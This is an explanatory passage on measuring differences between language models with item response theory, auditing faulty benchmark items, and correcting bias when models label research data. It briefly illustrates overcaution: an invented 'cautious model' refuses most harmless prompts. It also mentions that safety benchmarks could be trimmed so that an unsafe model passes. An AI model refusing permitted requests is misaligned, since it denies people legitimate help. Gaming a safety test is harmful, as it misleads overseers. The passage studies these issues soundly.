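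HarmBench contains direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on each kind, only one item was still flagged. This may be because the overall score mixes several abilities, so models with equal totals weren't well matched on the ability a particular item required. But the separate scores are calculated from the same items being tested, so the study can't rule out that matching on them also hid real differences between the companies.

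A comparison of closed and open models resembled item 1. Closed models averaged 78% and open ones 51%, but the test flagged no items after the models were matched on ability.

Zheng and Yang used DIF to find items that favour one model family. DIF can also compare languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 32% of MMLU items and 48% of items in MGSM, a set of translated maths problems, were significantly easier or harder in translation than in English, relative to the other items. For MMLU in Swahili, the figure was 69%. Equal scores in English are therefore weak evidence that two models will do equally well on the translated questions.

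### What large analyses have found

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed PSN-IRT, which estimates IRT parameters with neural networks, and applied it to 12 models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. PSN-IRT adds two parameters to the formula: a floor, the chance that even a very weak model gets the item right, and a ceiling, the chance that a very strong one does. Most items were too easy to separate the best models. Many had unusually high floors, which could mean that models had seen the answers in training. Low ceilings were common in GPQA Diamond and in TheoremQA, a science benchmark, and Zhou and colleagues attribute them to vague or flawed questions.

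PSN-IRT assumes a single ability, so it can't show that two equally able models have different strengths. It is more useful for choosing items. When Zhou and colleagues ranked the stronger models using all the items, the ranking agreed with human preference votes on 13 of 21 pairs of models. When they used only the 1,000 most informative items, it agreed on 20. This is a large improvement, but the comparison covered very few models.

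In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) allowed for models having different strengths. They analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and compared six ways abilities might be organised. They settled on one general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark. The general ability accounted for much of what the benchmarks had in common and rose steadily with model size.

The specific abilities behaved differently. Models with a chat template, which have generally been trained to follow instructions, were much stronger on the ability specific to IFEval, which tests instruction following. They were weaker on the ability specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, though this result was less stable. Hardy and colleagues also argue that two models can have equal scores on all six benchmarks and still differ in their underlying abilities, because they can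 get the same number of answers right on different items. They don't count how many pairs of models this applies to.

Benchmark names were an incomplete guide to where models differed. Some of the more flexible structures fitted well even when researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random, so a good fit alone doesn't show that a grouping is meaningful.

When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general ability, about 90% of those in the top 1% of the leaderboard stayed in the top 10%, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. They attribute the drop to noise in the leaderboard. A model could also fall because the measure of general ability leaves out real strengths specific to one benchmark.

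In *BenchMIRT* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) looked for separate abilities across 100 open models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It did not give the software any information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. Ai2 found two abilities, which it identifies as general reasoning and safety, and found them again when it repeated the analysis from scratch.

Some benchmarks didn't measure what their makers intended. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. Other benchmarks measured both reasoning and safety. WildJailbreak, for example, has 2,000 harmful prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer. Results on the harmful prompts correlated with safety, while results on the harmless ones correlated more with reasoning.

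Two invented models show what an average over both kinds can hide:

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 1,900 of 2,000 (95%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 88.9% |
| Helpful model | 1,760 of 2,000 (88%) | 240 of 250 (96%) | 88.9% |

Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright questions had much less to do with safety than the rest. Stewart and colleagues found a similar result with different models, and suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model has memorised it.

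BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of withheld marks, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average on the benchmark. BenchMIRT also used the difficulty of each question, so its higher score doesn't prove that two abilities are needed. In a fairer test on HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues found that three abilities predicted withheld marks better than the best model with one. All of the language models in BenchMIRT date from March 2025 or earlier, and other benchmarks might reveal other abilities.

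### What repeated runs add

Most of these analyses use one answer per model and item, so their estimates for single items are imprecise. PSN-IRT estimates four numbers for each item from 12 models' answers. If half of all comparable models would solve an item, the share that solve it in a random sample of 12 has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues report that their estimates changed fairly little when they refitted the method on random subsets of the items. But each refit used the same marks for the items it included, so this doesn't test how much the estimates would change if the models answered again.

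Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, added margins of error to PSN-IRT and could confidently separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of models. This is probably due more to the method's imprecise estimates of ability than to similarity between the models. The 12 models range from Gemma 2B to DeepSeek-V3, and a paired comparison on the 29,309 items he used should detect a gap of about one point.

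Repeated runs help show whether a failure is a real departure from the IRT prediction or just bad luck. Suppose IRT gives a model an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly. It will fail about 200 of them in a single run, so one failure is weak evidence of a departure. The chance of failing the same item five times in a row is 0.03%, so we'd expect this on fewer than one of the 1,000 items. If it happens on 50, the model has a real weakness on those items, or the items are faulty.

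If each model is run only once, item response theory (IRT) with a single ability per model also treats lasting differences between equally able models as luck. Separating those differences from luck requires repeated runs.

They don't make up for having few models, though, so a larger pool is still needed. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that difficulty and discrimination estimates for 1,000 MMLU-Pro items stayed fairly stable when any one developer's models were removed from a pool of 122.

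### Faulty items

Some differences between models come from mistakes in the benchmark. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have two defensible answers and the key accepts only one. Two models that answer everything else correctly, and choose between the defensible answers at random, will get different marks on about 15 questions. Both will score about 98.5%, and all the differences between them will come from the faulty key. If the models also had 210 real differences, the faulty questions would account for only about 7% of the total. Faulty questions therefore matter most when scores are close to 100%, as they now are on many benchmarks.

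A wrong answer key usually makes good models look more alike, but a model that has learned the key's mistakes can look different from the rest. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to rate answers, matched the key on 78% of the items they had identified as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. Skywork-Reward V2's training data may have included the benchmark's data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

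Errors are common even in prominent benchmarks. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard maths problems, to address errors in 42% of them, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised 1,143 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and classed another 689 as uncertain. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision.

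Other audits found fewer problems. *Jais 3* (2026) removed 5.3% of 69,168 Arabic benchmark items, but the share ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across benchmarks.

Cleaning a benchmark may hardly change the ranking. *From Small to Large* identified 125 doubtful medical questions, and removing them raised all twelve models' scores by two or three points. The order stayed the same except that two versions of DeepSeek V4, which had been tied at 86.83%, were now 0.3 points apart, a gap far too small to show that either is better.

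Faulty problems can also hide real differences. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a misstated problem. After correcting it, Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10% on this hardest tier, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. The tier had about 50 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points.

Some of the remaining failures are due to the models rather than the benchmark. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned items from 15 benchmarks to produce "platinum benchmarks", on which a reliable model should score 100%. The leading models of the time still failed some simple questions, including primary-school maths problems. Noise in the original benchmarks had hidden these failures.

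### How to find them

Models share so many errors that their agreement on an answer is poor evidence that the answer key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity benchmarks if at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. Checks against official sources showed that the key was wrong for 24% of the flagged questions and right for 65%.

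Land and Bikel's method gives more weight to which models disagree. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items and fitted the IRT formula to each item twice, once with a ceiling of 100% and once with zero. If the zero ceiling fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the keyed answer, which suggests that the key is wrong. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. Some of the errors had been copied from older benchmarks such as GSM8K.

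If most strong models share a mistake and one model gets the question right, these methods make the item look faulty, and deleting it would erase a real difference between the models. A person should read the suspicious items without knowing which model gave which answer. Auditors should also check some items that every model got right, as *From Small to Large* did, because a search based on disagreement will never find errors in those items. They can then report the discordance with and without the doubtful items.

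### Which records to keep and release

None of this is possible from a total score. A tester who wants others to find out where models differ should keep these records:

| Record | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Each item and its key | Sorting items by skill and finding faulty ones |
| The exact prompt | Separating lack of knowledge from the effect of wording |
| Model version, settings, software and tools | Repeating the run and recognising differences that don't come from the model |
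| Every answer from every run | Measuring self-disagreement and shared wrong answers |
| Every score and how the grader reached it | Finding marking errors |

*Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka, 2025) found that small changes in settings can change how models rank. In the Web of Lies example, BgGPT's answers would have shown whether it said yes every time.

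OpenEval, the archive of 10.7 million responses mentioned at the start, stores such records in a common format. It keeps the original item separate from the text the model received, and it can hold several scores for one response. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that benchmark reports should routinely include this material wherever that is legal and ethical. Without it, outsiders can't check whether a benchmark measures what its makers intended, regulators can't examine the evidence for a score they rely on, and users can't see how a model handles cases like their own.

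One objection to publishing questions is that they get into training data. The paper replies that developers can filter out only the questions they know about, and that published answers help outsiders investigate suspected contamination. The point about filtering holds only if developers actually filter. The paper also suggests keeping some items secret, giving access only to verified researchers, or delaying publication, none of which depends on developers' goodwill. Testers could also release the marks with item numbers but no question text. Others could then measure discordance and fit IRT models, but they couldn't see what the items have in common.

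Ai2 warns that someone could use the estimates that identify the most informative safety questions to remove those questions and produce a test that an unsafe model would pass. It considers the added transparency worth the risk, partly because people can already trim benchmarks with existing tools.

The other main objection is the extra work. Nobody has to run the models again, but someone has to convert, check and upload their existing answers. Shared formats and conversion software reduce that work for each contributor. Building a collection complete enough to compare any two models is much harder. OpenEval's 444 models and 160,000 items could form about 71 million model-item pairs, and the archive covers at most 15% of them.

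## Effects on research that uses models to label data

Researchers often have a model read thousands of texts and label each one, for example by whether a patient's notes mention a rash. These labels then become a variable in a statistical analysis, so the results can depend on which texts the model mislabels.

Suppose 40% of patients in both the treatment and control groups of a drug trial had a rash. Model A never reports a rash that didn't happen, but it misses 10% of the rashes in the treatment group and 20% in the control group. It therefore finds rashes in 36% of treated patients and 32% of control patients, so the drug seems to cause rashes when it has no effect on them. Model B has the opposite miss rates, so the same drug seems to prevent rashes. If the groups are equally large, both models are 94% accurate.

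### When errors bias a result

Let p be the true share of patients in a group who had the event, m the share of those events that the model misses, and f the share of the other patients for whom it raises a false alarm. Then

measured rate − true rate = (1 − p) × f − p × m

The right side is the model's average error in the group, counting each false alarm as +1 and each miss as −1. Subtracting one group from the other gives

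bias in the difference = average error in the treatment group − average error in the control group

If there are no false alarms, the bias is p₀m₀ − p₁m₁, where the subscript 1 marks the treatment group and 0 the control group. For model A, the bias is 8% − 4%, or 4 percentage points.

Yang and Wang give a general condition for regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several explanatory variables at once. The estimates are unbiased if the labeling errors average zero at every combination of values of those variables. In the drug trial, false alarms would have to balance misses within each group. If we only want the difference between the groups, the average error only has to be the same in each group.

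Yang and Wang also describe the condition as an equal error rate for all kinds of patients, which isn't enough for yes-or-no labels. If m and f are the same in both groups, then

measured difference = (1 − m − f) × true difference

If a model assigns one of two labels to each item and gets a random 15% wrong, the measured difference between two groups in how common a label is shrinks by 30%, even though the error rate is the same for both groups.

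Switching models can change an estimate only through the items that the two models label differently. If they disagree on 5% of the items in each of two groups, their estimates of the difference between the groups can be at most 10 percentage points apart. Even when the models rarely disagree, both estimates may be biased, because the models may make the same errors.

### A simulation with a known answer

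Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new antibiotic causes more adverse events than the older drug. They estimated its effect with a logistic regression that adjusted for time in hospital. The true coefficient was 1.0, meaning the drug multiplies a patient's odds of an adverse event by about 2.7.

Three simulated labellers then marked which records mentioned an event. The table gives Yang and Wang's coefficients, with event rates calculated from the settings of the simulation:

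| Labeller | Accuracy | Events found, new drug | Events found, old drug | Difference | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 19.7 points | 1.0 |
| 1: gets a random 15% of labels wrong | 85% | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8 points | 0.62 |
| 2: misses 25% of events with the new drug, 1% with the old | about 94% | 37.5% | 30.0% | 7.5 points | 0.37 |
| 3: misses 3% of events with the new drug, 30% with the old | about 94% | 48.5% | 21.2% | 27.3 points | 1.43 |

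Labeller 2's labels understate the drug's harm by more than half, and labeller 3's overstate it by more than a third. Both distort the result more than labeller 1's do, even though labeller 1 makes over twice as many errors. Yang and Wang chose these error patterns, so the simulation shows that accurate labels can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Two published studies with new labels

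Yang and Wang took two published studies in which people had labelled the texts. They had eight language models label the same texts, then repeated each analysis with the new labels.

In one study, James Kim and colleagues (2021) tested a literacy programme in a randomised trial with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 US schools. Pupils in the treatment group had themed lessons in science and social studies. Trained raters scored the pupils' argumentative writing for claim, evidence and conclusion. Based on the raters' scores, the programme had an effect size of 0.44 on writing about social studies.

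Scores from all eight models also gave a positive and significant effect, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B. For writing about science, the range was 0.11 to 0.22. Agreement with the human raters did not reliably predict the size of the effect. GPT-OSS 120B's scores had the highest correlation with the raters' scores, 0.73, but gave a modest effect, while Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.65 and gave the effect closest to 0.44.

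In the other study, Rozenas and Stukal (2019) examined how Russia's largest state television network reports economic news. Crowd workers had recorded whom each news fragment credited or blamed. The original analysis found that the network was about 24 percentage points more likely to link Russian officials to good news than to bad news.

Some models reproduced this result, including both versions of GPT-OSS. But Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B reversed the sign, and officials seemed to be linked more often to bad news. Gemma and GPT-OSS 120B gave different labels to 50% of the fragments, and disagreement across all pairs of labellers ranged from 29% to 66%. If this was a yes-or-no question, two labellers tossing coins would disagree half the time. Disagreement above that level suggests the models interpreted the question differently, perhaps because it isn't obvious when a report "attributes"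 news to someone.

### Did the models have equal benchmark scores?

Yang and Wang present the two re-analyses as showing a consequence of the disagreement they measured on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. But they don't show that the eight labelling models score equally on either benchmark. The models range from about 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 46% on MMLU-Pro in the repeated runs described earlier. Some of the variation in the results could come from weaker models labelling less accurately.

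The human labels may also contain errors, so 0.44 and 24 points may not be the true effects. The re-analyses still show that changing only the labelling model can change a study's result, and even its sign. This holds even if the human labels are wrong, because 0.19 and 0.35 can't both be the effect of one programme on the same essays.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, come closer to comparing equally good models. Three models labelled which of 1,412 online complaints contained accusations of wrongdoing. The complaints came from a study of whether Chinese officials conceal such accusations from their superiors. All three models had similarly high F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses.

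The odds that officials reported a complaint upwards were about 65% lower when it included an accusation of wrongdoing, according to the expert labels, but the reduction ranged from 32% to 85% when models labeled the data. The models had similar scores on the study's own labeling task, which is a more relevant test than a general benchmark.

### LLM hacking

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such errors change a study's conclusion. It defines "LLM hacking" as any case where the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it.

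The study used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one reached with human labels.

The risk was about 31% for the best models, about 50% for the smallest, and 53% for labels assigned at random. This risk is the average of two error rates, not the share of all hypotheses that gave a wrong result. With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the hypotheses without an effect seemed to have one, and 36% of the real effects disappeared or changed direction.

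Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a result counts as wrong even if the p-value only changes from 0.04 with human labels to 0.06 with a model's. Errors were most common near the 5% threshold, where a second group of human labellers might also have led to a different conclusion, but they were still frequent far from it. Even when a model's labels gave a significant effect in the right direction, the estimated size of the effect was off by 41% to 77% on average.

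A researcher who wants a particular result can also try many combinations of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a statistically significant effect. Each task had at least 90 combinations, and that many tests can easily produce a false positive by chance.

Averaged over prompts, each of the seven best models produced false effects for 26% to 30% of the hypotheses that had no true effect. For 70% of those hypotheses, there was at least one false effect across the seven models. This share would have been near 30% if the models had all failed on the same hypotheses. Models with nearly equal error rates therefore often led to wrong conclusions about different hypotheses, although differences between prompts explain some of this.

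Benchmark scores gave some indication of risk. Models above 50% on MMLU-Pro had an average risk of about 30%, compared with nearly 50% for models below 20%. A researcher can use the benchmark to rule out weak models, but two good models with similar scores may still lead to different conclusions.

### Comparing several models and choosing one in advance

Yang and Wang recommend repeating the main analysis with several strong but different models. If the results vary widely, as they did for Russian television, the conclusion depends on the choice of model.

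Agreement between models is less informative, because models share many errors. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, used labels from ten combinations of model and prompt to compare the incivility of Republican and Democratic legislators' tweets. Republicans appeared less civil with all ten sets of labels, and significantly so with eight, but Democrats appeared less civil with the human labels. Checking the result with several models would have made the wrong answer look reliable. The problem was milder in the literacy trial, where all eight models gave a smaller effect than the human raters did.

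Taking a majority vote reduces the number of labelling errors, but it doesn't make the remaining ones equally common in the groups that a study compares. Egami and Shin simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements and made the labellers' errors independent once the true label and the other variables were known, which favours voting. Even so, the 95% confidence interval from a vote of the three best labellers contained the true value in only 2% of the simulations. With 15 labellers, it did so in 54%.

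Choosing the model and prompt in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever combination gives the result they want, but the chosen model can still be biased. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register these choices publicly and report the results of every combination they registered.

### Correcting the result with human labels

To remove the bias, a researcher can have people label a random sample of the texts and measure the model's average error there. The basic estimator is

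corrected average = model's average over all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Take labeller 2 from the simulation, and suppose there are 5,000 patients in each group. People check 400 random records from each:

| | New drug | Old drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 2's event rate, all 5,000 records | 37.5% | 30.0% | 7.5 points |
| Events people found in the 400 | 206 | 118 | |
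| Events labeller 2 found in the same 400 | 158 | 117 | |
| Correction | +12.0 points | +0.25 points | |
| Corrected event rate | 49.5% | 30.25% | 19.25 points |
| Event rate from the human labels alone | 51.5% | 29.5% | 22.0 points |

The true difference is 19.7 points. The human labels alone also give an unbiased estimate, but its standard error is about 3.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the corrected estimate. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about three times as many labels.

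For a regression, each text needs its own corrected value. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write this as

corrected value = model label + (human label − model label) / chance of being in the sample

Texts outside the sample keep the model's label. In the example, each record has an 8% chance of being sampled, so a sampled event that labeller 2 missed gets the value 0 + 1/0.08 = 12.5. This value accounts for that miss and for similar misses among the unchecked records. The 48 misses in the new-drug sample add 600 events, which is 12% of 5,000. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected values.

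This basic method is called prediction-powered inference. In design-based supervised learning, the researcher first uses the sampled texts to learn how to predict the human label from the model's label and the study's other variables, then uses that prediction in the formula in place of the model's label.

Neither method requires assumptions about how the model errs, but both require a random sample in which the researcher knows each text's chance of selection. If people label only the most recent or the easiest texts, the model's errors on those texts may not represent its errors on the rest.

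*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel, 2026) tested the correction on the incomes of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920. A simple program guessed each person's gender from their name and mistook a third of the women for men. With these guesses, the estimated gap in log income between women and men was −0.71, while the true gap was −0.82. Correcting the estimate with the recorded gender of 326 randomly chosen taxpayers gave −0.81, with a confidence interval 36% narrower than the one from those 326 people alone.

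### When the model's labels are worth adding

The corrected average isn't always more precise than an average of the human labels alone. Johansen and colleagues explain that when there are many more texts than human labels, it is more precise if the model's errors vary less than the quantity being measured.

For a yes-or-no label that applies to a share p of the texts, the variance of the label is p(1 − p), and the variance of the model's errors is at most its error rate. An error rate below 25% is therefore low enough if half the texts are positive, but it may have to be below about 5% if only 5% are positive. A model that is 90% accurate can make the estimate less precise when the category is rare.

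Wang and Li compared the methods on real data with three recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3 32B. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in the estimated differences between groups, in percentage points. The ranges cover the three models:

| Method | Hate speech, 300 of 2,974 comments labelled by people | Protests, 450 of 4,271 events labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
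| Model labels without correction | 3.3–5.5 | 3.4–4.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.7–6.3 | 5.2–5.4 |
| Design-based supervised learning | 4.8–4.9 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Human labels alone | 5.2 | 5.2 |

On these two datasets, the basic correction was no better than ignoring the models, while design-based supervised learning gave a modest improvement. The uncorrected labels often came closest to the right answer because their bias happened to be smaller than the random error from a small human sample. Researchers can't count on this, because they can't tell from an uncorrected analysis whether the bias is large, as it was in the study of legislators' tweets.

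Wang and Li recommend asking the model for the probability of each category and keeping all the probabilities, instead of recording only the most likely category. A "hateful" label with a probability of 55% then counts differently from one with a probability of 99%. This reduced the error of prediction-powered inference by 3% to 21% and that of design-based supervised learning by 1% to 4%.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also got mixed results when they applied design-based supervised learning to the legislators' tweets. It brought every model's estimate close to the result from the full set of human labels. But when people labelled only 10% of the tweets, the confidence interval was 0.30 wide with the best model and 0.46 with the worst, compared with 0.25 for the human labels alone. Combining three open models narrowed the interval only to about the same width as the human labels alone.

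In three comparisons, *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that both debiasing methods beat expert labels alone. However, design-based supervised learning gave anomalous estimates on some datasets, and agreement between the experts and the model didn't predict which ones.

Baumann and colleagues found that correction greatly reduced false effects but made real ones easier to miss. Compared with mixing human and model labels, it raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, the risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20% on average, lower than with any method that used a model. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so better models may now help more. Researchers can check whether a model's labels help with their own data by calculating the confidence interval with and without them.

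### When the human labels are wrong or missing

These methods correct the model's labels towards the human ones. If people make systematic errors, the corrected estimate will contain them too.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a correction for errors in the human labels that are used to correct a model's labels. Ordinary labellers read a random sample of the texts, and an expert decides the label for a random part of that sample. The expert's labels correct the ordinary labels, which then correct the model's. In simulations and a test based on Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, as long as the ordinary labels contained useful information. The method does not remove any bias in the expert's judgment.

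Egami and Shin propose a method that needs labels from three or more models but none from humans. It estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the models. This works if the models' errors are independent of each other once we know the true label and measured features of the text, such as its length or difficulty.

The method gave a coefficient of −0.84 on the Chinese complaints, compared with −1.04 from the full set of expert labels. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the expert result in 86% of resamples. Design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels gave −1.28, and its intervals contained the expert result in 98% of resamples.

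The independence assumption is hard to accept for language models, which often choose the same wrong answer. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families and treating related models as one source. Three yes-or-no labels per text are too few to test the assumption, but four or more allow a partial test. If the assumption is in serious doubt, they advise collecting at least a small random sample of human labels, which researchers can use to test the assumption and correct the estimate.
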